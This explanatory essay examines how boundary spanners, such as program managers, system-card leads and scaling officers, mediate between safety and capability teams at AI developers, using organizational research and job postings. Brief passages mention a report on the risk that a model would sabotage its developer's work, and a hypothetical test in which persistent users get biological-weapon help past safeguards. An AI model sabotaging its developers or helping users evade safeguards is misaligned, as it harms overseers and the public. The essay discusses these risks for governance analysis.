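# How boundary-spanning roles mediate between safety and capability teams in AI organizations

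## What is a boundary-spanning role, and who holds one at an AI company?

Organizational researchers call a person a boundary spanner if they carry information, requests and agreements between groups that differ in knowledge, goals or status. Companies that build advanced AI models now advertise for such people in almost those words. These companies divide their technical staff into capability teams, which make the models more capable or ship products built on them, and safety teams, which find, measure and reduce the harm the models could do. The two groups need each other at every release, but they differ in training, deadlines and what they count as success.

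One example is the *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The job advertisement calls for a "critical bridge" between the research, inference, product and safety teams during major releases. Inference staff run the finished model on servers for customers. Much of the program manager's work concerns classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Suppose the safety team finds, a week before a launch, that a classifier misses one kind of dangerous request. A stricter setting would catch those requests but also block harmless ones, and the product managers will object. A larger classifier would need computing capacity that the inference staff have already allotted. The program manager has to take the test result to each group, explain what it means for its work, and get a decision before the launch.

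It is less clear who makes the decision. The advertisement describes the program manager as "driving go/no-go calls", which could mean deciding or making sure that someone else decides on time. The difference is whether the manager has stop authority, the formal power to delay or halt a training run, deployment or release, which even someone indispensable to a launch may lack.

The same program manager writes the launch checklist, which covers classifier settings, monitoring thresholds and steps for undoing a release that goes wrong. The checklist is a boundary object, meaning a document, tool or measure that several groups use together but interpret differently. An engineer may read it as a list of settings to apply, a product manager as the work left before the release, and a safety researcher as the minimum conditions for going ahead.

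Where a boundary spanner sits in the company also matters. Embedding means placing safety or security staff inside the teams whose work they assess. An embedded researcher hears about problems early but depends on the goodwill of colleagues who want to ship. That dependence can lead to capture, in which someone whose job is to check a group comes to serve that group's interests. A boundary spanner who keeps a distance instead risks sidelining, in which the company abolishes the role or keeps it without letting it affect decisions. For example, a safety lead is sidelined if executives receive the lead's reports only after settling the launch date.

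*Crowding at the frontier* (2015), a review of more than 100 sources, found that definitions of "boundary spanner", "gatekeeper" and "knowledge broker" overlap, and that nobody had compared the three systematically. The broad definition of "boundary spanner" covers most of what the other two terms describe. It fits AI companies well enough, since their job titles follow no common scheme.

### Why organizations split up and then need people to reconnect them

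Hax and Majluf (1979), in *Organization Design*, observe that an organization breaks a complex task into simpler ones and then has to coordinate them. Many firms divide the work by specialty, with separate departments for functions such as research, production and sales. Specialists who work side by side become very good at what they do and can look forward to a career among their peers. But each department sees only part of the problem. Decisions move upward because all the relevant facts are available only at the top, and the general manager ends up arbitrating between specialties that have grown parochial.

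An AI developer with separate safety, research and product departments should expect the same drift. Without people working between the departments, every disagreement over a worrying test result would go to the chief executive, usually late and in terms that only one side fully understands.

Hax and Majluf also describe the main alternative, in which a manager is responsible for a whole product line and so has good reason to settle disputes directly with other managers. The drawback is a gap between responsibility and authority. If two product lines share a factory, at least one manager is responsible for output that he or she doesn't control. Boundary spanners at AI companies are often in that position, responsible for a document or a safeguard that other people have to produce.

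The classic study of how firms handle the problem is Lawrence and Lorsch's *Organization and environment* (1967), which examined American firms in the chemical, food and packaging industries. According to a summary by the podcast Talking About Organizations, their journal article from the same year set out the method on six industrial firms. They used questionnaires and interviews with senior executives to study three departments in each firm, each of which dealt with a different part of the outside world. Sales faced the market, production faced technical and economic conditions, and research and development faced the state of the science.

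Lawrence and Lorsch then examined differentiation and integration in every firm. Differentiation is the degree to which departments differ in structure and outlook, as when a laboratory plans years ahead while the sales force focuses on this quarter's orders. Integration is how well the departments work together. Differentiation makes integration harder because people who think differently find it harder to agree. A firm could improve integration by making its departments more alike, but its laboratory would then do worse science and its sales force would know less about customers. The most economically successful firms achieved both differentiation and integration. How much of each a firm needed depended on its environment, so Talking About Organizations' *Rack BC — Contingency Theory* places the work in the school of thought that no single structure is best.

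Lawrence and Lorsch used the term "integrators" for people whose job was to bring departments to joint decisions. According to Buteau's blog digest of their work, a thin secondary source, integrators in the more successful firms drew their influence more from competence and knowledge than from formal rank. Those firms also brought conflicts between departments into the open and resolved them, helped by a sense of shared goals.

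Applied to AI, the finding suggests that a developer shouldn't try to make its safety researchers think like product managers, and that a go-between whose technical knowledge both sides respect will achieve more than one with only a title. But the sample was small, the data came largely from executives' own accounts, and a comparison of this kind cannot show that integration caused the success. A bigger problem is that Lawrence and Lorsch measured success by economic performance. The departments they studied all gained when the product sold, so an integrator in a packaging firm, for example, succeeded when everyone agreed and the goods shipped. A boundary spanner between safety and capability teams may sometimes succeed only if the product isn't released.

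### Translating, approving and inspecting

A single job may combine three functions that are worth separating: inspecting, translating and approving. Suppose a test suggests that a new model gives real help with one step in making a biological weapon. Inspecting means running the test, checking that the result is sound and looking for what the developers missed. Translating means telling the launch team what the result implies for them, such as which safeguard the model now needs and how long it will take to build, and telling the safety team which fixes are feasible. Approving means deciding whether the release goes ahead, with the authority to stop it.

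Translation, inspection and approval make different demands. A translator needs trust and earns it by being useful to both sides. An inspector has to report findings that a team would prefer to keep quiet, and an approver has to answer for the outcome. Combining the three functions in one job saves time and keeps the knowledge with one person, but engineers may tell less to a friendly colleague who can also block their launch. The integrators Lawrence and Lorsch described were mostly translators, so their results apply largely to translation and much less to inspection or approval.

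### The jobs at AI developers

The translating jobs are the easiest to find. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, reporting on its testing, risks and safeguards, and advertises a job leading the card's production under the title *Research Operations, External Artifacts*. The system card lead is embedded with research and safety teams through each launch and coordinates dozens of contributors, including capabilities researchers. Anthropic describes the job as "part project management, part translation" and asks for someone who can influence people without direct authority over them. The lead also inspects the work, and has to push back when a researcher's explanation isn't coherent and catch places where the draft departs from what staff have written internally.

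OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* describes a similar role, turning technical findings into system cards and other public documents. The editor belongs to the safety organization and works with researchers, red-teamers (staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses), lawyers and product marketers. OpenAI's careers page lists the job under marketing, whereas Anthropic asks its system card lead for "non-marketing prose". The marketing category proves little about how the editor works, but the posting does show how many groups have an interest in the wording of a safety document.

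Some people in boundary-spanning roles work earlier in the process. OpenAI's job posting *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes a "central node" between technical, governance and policy staff. This person works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, checks that the company's tests cover those routes, and explains to colleagues why an expensive safeguard is worth building. At Anthropic, a program manager maintains the company's safety framework, its published rules linking measured model capabilities to required safeguards. The posting, *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, calls for experience as "connective tissue" among people with different vocabularies and incentives. Before each launch, the program manager gathers the required reviews from the security and safeguards teams, looks for gaps while there is still time to close them, and turns technical reports into short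 decision memos. When a decision is needed, the program manager brings in the people responsible for the policy.

The head of preparedness at OpenAI is a more senior post that focuses more on inspection. Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025 that the company was offering $555,000 a year plus equity, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned applicants of "a stressful job". OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* makes the holder directly responsible for tests of dangerous capabilities, models of how harm might occur, and the resulting safeguards. The holder leads a small team and relies on the rest of the company to adopt its work. They must also make sure that test results "directly inform" launch decisions, but this wording does not give them authority to make those decisions.

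Only one of these roles, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, clearly includes the power to approve decisions. The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's safety framework, requires the company to have this officer, who approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources, and reviews major contracts for consistency with it. The officer and the chief executive together give final approval to each risk report, Anthropic's periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. They then send their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company.

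The officer also receives reports from staff who think the company has broken the policy, so the person who approves a launch may hear complaints that it should not have been approved. To address this, Anthropic lets staff go instead to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Complaints about the officer's own conduct go to at least one board member.

| Job | Developer | Main function | Stated part in a launch decision | Advertised base salary |
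|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical program manager, safeguards | Anthropic | Translating | Drives go/no-go calls | $290,000–365,000 |
| Program manager, scaling policy | Anthropic | Translating, some inspecting | Gathers reviews, brings in policy owners | $190,000–235,000 |
| System card lead | Anthropic | Translating, some inspecting | None | $260,000–310,000 |
| Safety transparency editor | OpenAI | Translating | None | $220,000–245,000 |
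| Threat modeler | OpenAI | Translating and inspecting | Explains priorities | $325,000 |
| Head of preparedness | OpenAI | Inspecting and translating | Ensures that results inform it | $555,000 |
| Responsible scaling officer | Anthropic | Approving, some inspecting | Approves | Not advertised |

None of the six job advertisements explicitly gives the holder the power to stop a release. Even the best-paid role comes with a duty to influence the release decision, but no stated right to make it.

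Another boundary runs between the developer and outside evaluators. Anthropic describes a procedure for working with these reviewers but does not assign it to a named post. Someone must send them the risk report within a week of its going to the board, ask them for public comments within 30 days, and answer their questions in between. The reviewers see a version with almost nothing removed, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish criticism so long as they protect confidential information. The contact person translates between the company and the reviewers and helps determine how much the reviewers can inspect. Under a change that Anthropic (2026) dates to April of that year, the trust has the power to approve the selection of reviewers and to request a review itself.

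### Where the categories blur

The embedded safety researcher is the hardest of these jobs to classify, because the line between safety work and capability work is unclear. Learning from human preferences, for example, serves both. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then pushes the first model toward answers that the second one scores highly. Developers use the technique to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes models follow instructions better, which customers pay for. Similarly, a test of how well a model finds flaws in software measures both a danger and a selling point.

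The companies themselves describe safety and capability work in overlapping terms. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* describes the safety research team's aim as advancing "our capabilities" for building safe behavior into models. Anthropic's advertisements list *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alongside GPT-3, an early large language model, and research on how performance grows with scale as earlier work that the company's research continues. Company structure can also make the two kinds of work harder to separate. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI put safety and research under a single vice president in July 2026. A researcher who improves a training method inside a capability team may be doing safety work, capability work or both, and the answer can depend on what colleagues later do with the method. The terms "safety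 team" and "capability team" therefore best describe a group's main task, not all of its work.

Few researchers have observed this from inside the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Job advertisements and policies show what an employer wants or promises, but not how often a program manager's warning changes a launch. Outsiders can struggle to establish even basic facts. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, and OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams each took charge of a risk area, such as biology or cybersecurity, but they disagreed about whether this arrangement still amounted to a team.

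## How do boundary spanners carry knowledge between groups?

Researchers have studied boundary spanners in industrial laboratories since the 1960s, usually by asking engineers whom they talked to about technical problems and mapping the answers. Allen and Cohen published such maps for two research and development laboratories in 1969. The people who supplied their colleagues with information either read more of the technical literature than others did or made more use of contacts outside the organization. Researchers came to call these people gatekeepers, and most engineers got outside knowledge through them.

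Thomas Allen extended the work to more laboratories in *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977). According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides based on the book, the staff who communicated most read significantly more professional journals than their colleagues in nine of ten laboratories, and had significantly more outside contacts in all seven laboratories with data on contacts. Gatekeepers were among the best technical performers and everyone knew who they were, yet they mostly worked at the first level of supervision or below. According to the slides, management cannot create gatekeepers. Surveys of who talks to whom can't prove that, but *A longitudinal analysis of technical communication in research and development* (Taylor, 1977) offers some support. Taylor followed 184 engineers in one laboratory for five years and found that gatekeepers were identified consistently through reorganizations.

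*External Communication and Project Performance* (Katz and Tushman, 1979) traces the need for gatekeepers to specialization. People who work on the same problems every day develop a shorthand, which saves them time but confuses outsiders. To a software engineer, for example, a "regression" is something that used to work and no longer does, while to a statistician it is a way of fitting a line to data. Katz and Tushman call the resulting difficulty "communication impedance". A gatekeeper, who knows both vocabularies, picks up outside knowledge, works out what it means for the group's problem, and restates it in the group's terms. Some gatekeepers may also coach their colleagues until they can talk to outsiders directly.

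Katz and Tushman looked for these effects at the research and development facility of a large American corporation, where 345 professionals worked on 61 projects. On one randomly chosen day a week for fifteen weeks, the staff listed everyone they had spoken to about their work. Katz and Tushman classified people as gatekeepers if they were in the top fifth for contact both within the department and outside the corporation. Nine senior managers used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew.

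On average, projects with gatekeepers scored 4.70 and projects without them 4.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But results differed by type of project. Development projects, which turned existing knowledge into new products, did better with a gatekeeper (a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while research projects did worse (−0.47). Projects that improved existing products did about equally well with or without one. Katz and Tushman reason that scientists already share a language with scientists elsewhere, so a go-between only adds a step, whereas development engineers define their problems in their own company's terms and need someone to interpret.

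Among development projects without a gatekeeper, managers gave lower ratings to those whose staff talked more to outsiders. Among those with a gatekeeper, projects with more outside contact got higher ratings, even when Katz and Tushman excluded the gatekeeper's own conversations. This fits the idea that gatekeepers coach their colleagues. But the evidence includes only eight development projects with gatekeepers, and the cause could run the other way, since a team in trouble may seek outside help.

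Being a supervisor did not make up for a lack of strong ties. Among supervisors of development and product-improvement projects who weren't gatekeepers, those who talked more to outsiders had lower-rated projects. Katz and Tushman also cite earlier research in which people with many outside contacts were often isolated among their own colleagues and performed poorly. The slides based on Allen's work describe a similar problem between countries. Engineers who had returned from working abroad could link their laboratory to foreign research, whereas visiting foreigners had many contacts abroad but too few locally. A safety specialist who has just joined a capability team is in much the same position as those visitors.

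Tushman's 1977 article on boundary roles describes the same two-step flow, according to the summary in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Managing the Innovation Process*. In *Characteristics and External Orientations of Boundary Spanning Individuals*, Tushman and Scanlan (1981) found that boundary spanners' traits depended on their unit's work and on which boundary they crossed. They argued elsewhere that a spanner between departments has to understand how people on both sides interpret information. General competence is therefore not enough. For example, a biologist whom outside academics respect may have little influence with the engineers preparing a launch.

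The difference between research and development projects also suggests where AI companies most need boundary spanners. Safety and capability researchers both train models and read many of the same papers, so they may do better to discuss training methods directly. A launch is more like a development project because it involves internal deadlines, product names and company-specific thresholds, so a boundary spanner should help more there.

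### When understanding is not enough

Gatekeeper research treats the boundary between groups mainly as a language problem. Carlile (2004), in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, identifies three kinds of boundary and the process needed to cross each.

- **Syntactic boundary:** the groups lack a shared vocabulary. One engineer gives a measurement in inches and another reads it as centimeters. Once they agree on units, they only have to *transfer* the information.
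- **Semantic boundary:** the groups share the words but interpret the facts differently. One department calls a part strong enough because it survives normal use, and another calls it too weak because it would break in a crash. Someone has to *translate*, which means showing each side what the other is assuming.
- **Pragmatic boundary:** at least one group stands to lose by agreeing. Both departments accept that the part should be stronger, but one of them has already paid for the machines that make the weak version. To settle the matter, people have to *transform* what they know and do, for instance by redesigning the part so that most of the machines remain useful.

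Carlile connects these difficulties to the way knowledge builds up over time. People invest years in learning a method, and the method shapes their tools, plans and reputations. New knowledge from another group can make some of that investment worthless. Carlile describes the resulting mismatches as both political and practical.

Better communication helps at the syntactic and semantic boundaries, where the groups disagree only because one of them hasn't explained something it could. At the pragmatic boundary, each group may be able to state the other's position accurately and still reject it. A clearer explanation may even harden the opposition by showing the losing group how much it would lose. To resolve the disagreement, someone has to change the losses, divide them differently, or have the authority to impose them.

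The three boundaries can also be hard to tell apart from outside. A group with something to lose has good reason to keep questioning definitions and methods, since doubting a measurement sounds better than admitting that the result would hurt its quarterly results. A boundary spanner who takes every such question at face value will keep translating long after it has stopped helping.

### Why appointed boundary spanners often fail to span

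Levina and Vaast, in *The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice* (2005), distinguish people whom managers appoint to span a boundary from people who actually do it. Each researcher had spent months inside a different organization. One thought that appointing boundary spanners only created obstacles, while the other had seen an appointed spanner make the crucial difference. They compared their notes to find out why.

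The successful appointee, Dominique, worked at a French insurer given the pseudonym Insura. About 400 people at its headquarters designed products and marketing for sales agents across the country. The agents found the material too abstract and made their own posters. The general manager put Dominique in charge of an intranet, an internal website meant to bring the two groups together. He had spent twenty years as a sales agent and team manager, then the last five as a computing specialist at headquarters. This experience made him seem ideal for the job, but he designed the site without consulting the agents, and for six months they used it for little except reporting their sales.

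When Dominique saw the usage figures, he went to visit about 40 local teams. The agents spoke freely because they remembered him as a successful salesman. He then added a page where they could ask headquarters questions, and he and the department heads assigned six people to answer them. He insisted that answers arrive within 24 hours and run no longer than two paragraphs, so headquarters staff had to change the way they worked. The agents began to use the site.

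Dominique also wanted agents to post their best sales methods, which they had kept to themselves because sharing meant giving away an advantage. This was a pragmatic boundary, and explaining how sharing would benefit the company would probably not have been enough. Dominique persuaded some old colleagues to contribute and put their photographs on the site. Contributors gained a reputation among their peers, which partly made up for the advantage they gave away, and other agents then contributed too.

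In the other case, Eserve, a web consultancy, was building a site for Pubco, a publisher. The companies appointed four people to manage the relationship, but none of them connected the two sides during the planning stage. Eserve's lead on the account said he would always represent his own team's needs. Pubco's coordinator, Maya, knew the publisher's marketing well but had never worked on the web, and the consultants didn't respect her. When she gave Eserve's managers Pubco's strategic plan and market analysis, they called the documents "useless pieces of paper" and didn't pass them on to the consultants doing the work.

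Relations improved once two junior consultants started meeting three Pubco employees directly. Nobody had named them as go-betweens, but both sides learned each other's business language as they worked out the site's requirements. The consultants came to doubt the strategy that Eserve had recommended and told their Pubco counterparts so, at some risk to their careers. The Pubco staff reported the conversation to Maya, as the official procedure required. Her appointment had not given her enough standing to span the boundary herself, but it did give her the power to stop others from doing so, and she reprimanded the consultants for going outside the ranks.

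Levina and Vaast conclude that a boundary spanner needs three things. The person needs access to both groups' work and enough involvement to understand it, though not full membership of either group. Both groups also have to accept the person as someone who can negotiate on behalf of others. The person has to want the role too, usually because connecting the groups offers better prospects than staying loyal to one. Dominique eventually had all three, but Eserve's account lead lacked the inclination and Maya lacked acceptance. Official appointment was not itself the problem, since Wendy, a new Eserve project manager who joined the requirements group, did become a real go-between. Appointment provided resources and legitimacy that willing people could use to connect the groups, but unwilling people could use their position to obstruct.

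Boundary spanners must be willing to do the role, which complicates Allen's picture of the gatekeeper as a top performer. Levina and Vaast warn that star professionals may be unwilling to take even a limited part in another group's work, and suggest that a less distinguished person may sometimes be the better choice. The two findings are compatible if willingness depends on what the job involves. Allen's gatekeepers kept doing the technical work that had earned them respect, and colleagues still came to them. A full-time coordinating post would take a star away from that work. An AI company might therefore do better to offer a respected researcher a part-time boundary-spanning role than a permanent move out of research.

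Successful spanning also made the joint group's work harder for outsiders to understand. Eserve's graphic designers, who joined late and rarely met the client, couldn't understand the requirements the group had written and sometimes threw the documents away. At an AI company, the work of a close group of safety and launch staff could become just as hard for other safety researchers to follow.

Two cases can't show how often appointed boundary spanners fail, and Levina and Vaast derived their three conditions from the same events that the conditions explain. Still, months of direct observation let them see that Maya was not a strong link to Eserve, even though she attended many meetings with them. A survey of contacts would have missed this because it would have counted only her conversations.

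### A worrying test result two weeks before release

A hypothetical AI developer is two weeks from a release. Its safety team has asked 40 people with no biology training to plan a laboratory procedure useful for making a biological weapon. Twenty had the new model and twenty had only a search engine. Experts judged nine of the model group's plans workable, compared with four of the search group's. A program manager who used to train models takes the result to the launch team.

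In its summary, the safety team reports "uplift on the helpful-only checkpoint". Uplift is help beyond what people could get elsewhere. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and developers train the helpful-only version to answer everything so that testers can see what the model can do. The launch engineers don't know the phrase and assume that the safety team tested the version customers will get. To transfer the knowledge across this syntactic boundary, the program manager spends an afternoon explaining the terms and marking which version each test used.

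The teams now know what happened but disagree about what it means. A launch engineer says that even if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large in its favor about 9 percent of the time. By the common scientific standard of 5 percent, the test has not established an effect. A safety researcher says the same numbers show that the model may have doubled people's success rate, but the test was too small to settle the matter. Neither is mistaken, because the engineer is asking whether the test proves that the model helps, while the researcher is asking whether the company can rule it out.

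The program manager translates by setting out both questions and asking what further evidence would help answer them. The teams agree to test the release version with its safeguards switched on. Three days later, the testers report that this version refuses casual requests, but a persistent user can get the same help within an hour. Both teams now accept that the danger is probably real. They also agree that a new classifier for this topic would deal with most of it and would take five weeks to build and check.

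The release is eleven days away, and waiting for the classifier would delay it by more than three weeks. The launch team would lose computing capacity it has reserved and perhaps its lead over a competitor. If the safety team concedes, colleagues will learn that it relaxes its thresholds under pressure. The teams have reached a pragmatic boundary, where their interests conflict, and presenting the test results again won't change what either side stands to lose. The launch engineers may start to question the sample size again, although they accepted the finding days ago. A boundary spanner can check whether the stakes are behind this by asking the engineers whether they would still have doubts if a delay did no harm.

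To transform the problem, the program manager looks for a release that both teams could accept. The company might launch on time for business customers whose identity it has checked, and block the whole topic with a crude filter until the classifier is ready. The launch team would delay its public release by a few weeks, frustrate some legitimate biologists, and have two of its engineers help build the classifier. The safety team would have to rely on a filter it has had little time to test.

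Whether the launch team accepts a restricted launch depends largely on what happens if the two teams can't agree. The launch team has little reason to compromise if the model will go out on schedule anyway, but a restricted launch is attractive if the alternative is a delay. The program manager can design and explain the compromise, but only someone with the authority to stop a release can make delay the default. If no compromise is safe enough, that person has to choose between the two groups.

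### Two predictions for AI companies

If this account is right, **appointing a boundary spanner who lacks standing among capability researchers will change little**. A developer could test this by adapting Katz and Tushman's survey. Each week it would ask capability researchers whom they had consulted about safety and record which training plans and safeguards changed after a safety finding. The prediction would be wrong if newcomers whom nobody consulted led to as many changes as people the researchers already trusted. The test would have to compare similar launches, since a company may send its most respected people to the most troubled ones.

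A developer that found that the prediction held would have reason to look at its existing networks before advertising a job. *Which employees help different business units learn from each other*, a research summary from the Journal of Management Studies, recommends mapping who already exchanges knowledge across units and giving those people training and support. As another option, it suggests picking employees who take the initiative and already have a good sense of who knows what.

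The second prediction is that **translation alone will fail when a fix would delay a launch**. To test it, a developer could sort past safety findings of similar severity by how much delay the recommended fix would have caused. A clear explanation should usually have been enough when the fix caused no delay, but when it threatened the launch date, the company should have acted mainly if the boundary spanner had something to offer in return or could call on someone with the authority to stop the launch. The prediction would fail if well-explained findings delayed launches just as often when the boundary spanner had neither.

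The objection to Lawrence and Lorsch's work applies here too, because much of this research studied groups whose goals were compatible. Engineers at the laboratory Katz and Tushman studied had no reason to want outside knowledge kept out. The managers who rated the projects considered schedule, budget and cooperation with other departments, so a gatekeeper who brought in a good reason to cancel a project might have lowered its score. Katz and Tushman also state that they did not investigate power or decision making. Carlile does take conflicting interests seriously, but in settings where people want innovation. Eserve and Pubco also shared a goal despite their quarrels, since both wanted a website.

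The objection weakens the first prediction more than the second. Standing among capability researchers may matter less when the message is "don't ship", because even a trusted colleague may not persuade people to accept a large loss. That standing may also be harder to keep if the boundary spanner loses some of it with every unwelcome finding and faces role conflict from serving two groups. But if good translators sometimes failed even when everyone wanted the product to succeed, they should fail more often when one group's success may mean stopping the other's work.

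## What do shared documents and thresholds do, and when do they fail?

Safety and capability teams share much of what they know through test reports, launch checklists, system cards and safety frameworks. Many boundary spanners spend their days producing these documents or persuading people to use them. The theory of such boundary objects goes back to Star and Griesemer's (1989) *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of how a zoology museum in California did successful science with the help of people who wanted quite different things from it.

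### Cooperation without agreement

Annie Alexander founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She wanted a record of the state's animals before farms and towns displaced them. Joseph Grinnell, the first director, wanted evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors liked camping and hoped to contribute to science and conservation, while university administrators cared about funding and prestige. Trappers mostly wanted to sell skins, and Alexander complained in a letter that they could hardly kill an animal without "whacking him on the head", which broke the skull.

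Grinnell gave these people a method rather than trying to convert them to his theory. Collectors used a standard notebook format to record where and when they caught each animal, and they preserved the body in a standard way. Star and Griesemer argue that this worked because the rules covered how to do the job but not why. A collector who knew nothing about evolution could follow them, and a biologist could use the results decades later. Collectors had to meet the rules if they wanted money or scientific recognition, but Grinnell kept the rules simple enough that people would still collect for him.

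The groups also needed things they could all use. Star and Griesemer define a boundary object as something "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but robust enough for everyone to recognize as the same thing. Its structure is loose when the groups use it together, and each group makes it more precise for its own work. Star and Griesemer found four types at the museum. The examples from AI companies in the table are extrapolations.

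| Type | How it works | At the museum | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Each group takes what it needs from an indexed collection | Stored specimens | A database of test results |
| Ideal type | A description is vague enough to fit many cases | The concept of a species | A capability threshold |
| Coincident boundaries | Groups share an outline and fill it in differently | Maps of California, with campsites for collectors and ecological zones for biologists | A named model, which is a trained network to researchers and a product to sales staff |
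| Standardized form | Scattered people report in the same format | The form collectors filled in for each animal | A launch checklist |

Star and Griesemer call their analysis suggestive, and acknowledge that the surviving records cover Grinnell and Alexander much more fully than the collectors and trappers. A larger problem with applying the study to AI is that the museum's groups seldom had to agree on what a specimen meant. The same squirrel could serve Grinnell as evidence, Alexander as a piece of vanishing California and the trapper as something to sell, but a threshold that governs a release has to give everyone the same answer.

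Alexander could usually settle practical matters that needed a single answer, because she paid for the building and the salaries, hired and fired staff, and approved expeditions in advance. The museum therefore combined loose meanings with firm authority over money and people.

### A term stretched to cover almost anything

By April 2016, Google Scholar listed more than 6,300 citations of the museum study. *Boundary Objects in Information Science* (Huvila, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) lists things that researchers had analyzed as boundary objects, including musical scores, metaphors, cancer, gender and water.

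Star objected to this stretching in *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010). Most researchers had focused on the fact that different groups can interpret the same object differently, which is true of nearly everything, and had neglected the rest of the original idea. A boundary object also has to fit the information and working arrangements the groups need, and the groups have to move back and forth between the loose version they share and the precise versions they make for themselves. Star added that the concept isn't useful at every scale. In Huvila and colleagues' summary, boundary objects don't work between communities that are too large and varied, or too small and alike.

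By this stricter standard, a capability threshold is a boundary object if safety researchers turn it into tests, engineers turn it into safeguards, and both return to the shared wording when the results arrive. A statement of principles that no team consults before a launch doesn't qualify, however many ways people can interpret it. Levina and Vaast similarly distinguish objects that managers designate as bridges from objects that people actually use. The French insurer's intranet was mostly a designated bridge until Dominique changed it.

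Some shared ideas are also too agreeable to settle anything. Huvila and colleagues describe a category of "visionary" boundary objects, such as codes of best practice, that nobody can argue against. "Responsible scaling" may be one of these. No one at an AI company will oppose it, but people who support it can still disagree about whether to delay a particular model.

The review also suggests that boundary objects survive changes to their own content better than changes to the groups that use them, and that reorganizations can destroy them. If an AI developer breaks up the team that knew how to test for a threshold, the threshold's wording may stay the same while nobody remembers what would count as crossing the threshold.

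### Drawings, risk reports and control

Shared objects can also settle who controls the work. In *Object Lessons* (2003), the organizational researcher Beth Bechky described engineers, technicians and assemblers at a company that made chip-manufacturing equipment. Engineering drawings and the machines themselves helped the three groups solve problems together. But authority over these objects also marked which work belonged to which group, and could reinforce or shift the existing division. Similarly, two people at an AI company may both contribute to a system card, but the one who approves the final wording has more power than the one who can only comment.

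*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compares risk managers at two British banks, Saxon and Anglo. Although the two groups had the same influence in theory, Saxon's risk managers took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialties.

Saxon's risk managers looked for important problems where they could apply their expertise, then built tools, such as quarterly risk reports, to share that expertise with others. They used business managers' insights and made sure everyone could understand the findings, but kept control of how the tools were designed and used. Anglo's group was strong in only some of these skills. Using managers' input while keeping control is hard to sustain, because managers may ignore a measure that risk staff wrote alone, and one they can rewrite may stop restraining them.

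A comparison of two banks can't show how much of the difference came from the tools. Influencing what managers pay attention to is also different from preventing bad decisions, because executives may welcome a report whose conclusions suit them. Even so, the comparison gives AI safety teams a reason to care about who designs a test and who can change it, as well as who presents the result.

Under Anthropic's procedure for risk reports, internal experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in its methods and reasoning, and the colleagues' comments go with it to everyone who approves or receives it. If the procedure works as written, the people who decide will receive an objection even if the drafters reject it.

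Research on AI checklists points to similar benefits and limits. In *Co-Designing Checklists* (2020), Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for fairness in AI systems. They found that a checklist could formalize improvised habits and give more influence to employees who were already raising concerns. They also warned that its effect may depend on the organization's culture. Because the study was about designing a checklist, it can't show how often one would change a product.

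### How four people might read the same words

One threshold in Anthropic's safety framework concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain these weapons and use them. Suppose the same wording had been adopted by the hypothetical developer whose testers found nine workable plans with the model and four without it.

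A capability researcher might read "significantly" as a statistical term while a safety researcher reads it in its ordinary sense, which would turn the teams' earlier disagreement about chance into one about the rule. A product manager might argue that the threshold applies only to the version customers will get. The company's lawyer might notice that Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. If the test participants had no such degree, they were outside the group the threshold describes.

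Each of these readings is plausible, and before the test all four people could have supported the threshold, each assuming it meant what they would have written. If the company had insisted on a number, they would have had to argue about it earlier, perhaps before anyone knew what a sensible number was. Loose wording lets a company adopt a rule while the science is unsettled, but it postpones the disagreement until each reading implies a different decision, the launch team has a release date to protect, and the argument is over several weeks of delay.

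System cards can also be read in several ways. The cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 dealt with a different threshold, at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates, both cards noted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". A safety researcher could take this as a warning to prepare stronger safeguards, and a capability researcher could take it as a sign that the tests needed replacing. A product manager could focus on the formal finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. A lawyer might value the sentence most as a record that the company had disclosed its doubts.

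Anthropic treated Opus 4.6 as below the threshold. But because its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked, it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

Precise rules make missed deadlines easy to see, but they can require tests too often or call for measurements that nobody knows how to make. Anthropic's first framework required tests every three months, and in 2024 the company admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late. The deadline had also pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods, so Anthropic extended it to six months. The framework also called for a sixfold safety margin between tested models and dangerous ones. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish that margin, and Anthropic concluded that existing techniques couldn't do so with confidence.

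### Five wordings in 21 months

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how these disputes develop. The company added it in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both levels with a single threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one year.

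Readers soon noticed that this could mean either that AI doubles the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it doubles the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic explained that it meant the overall rate.

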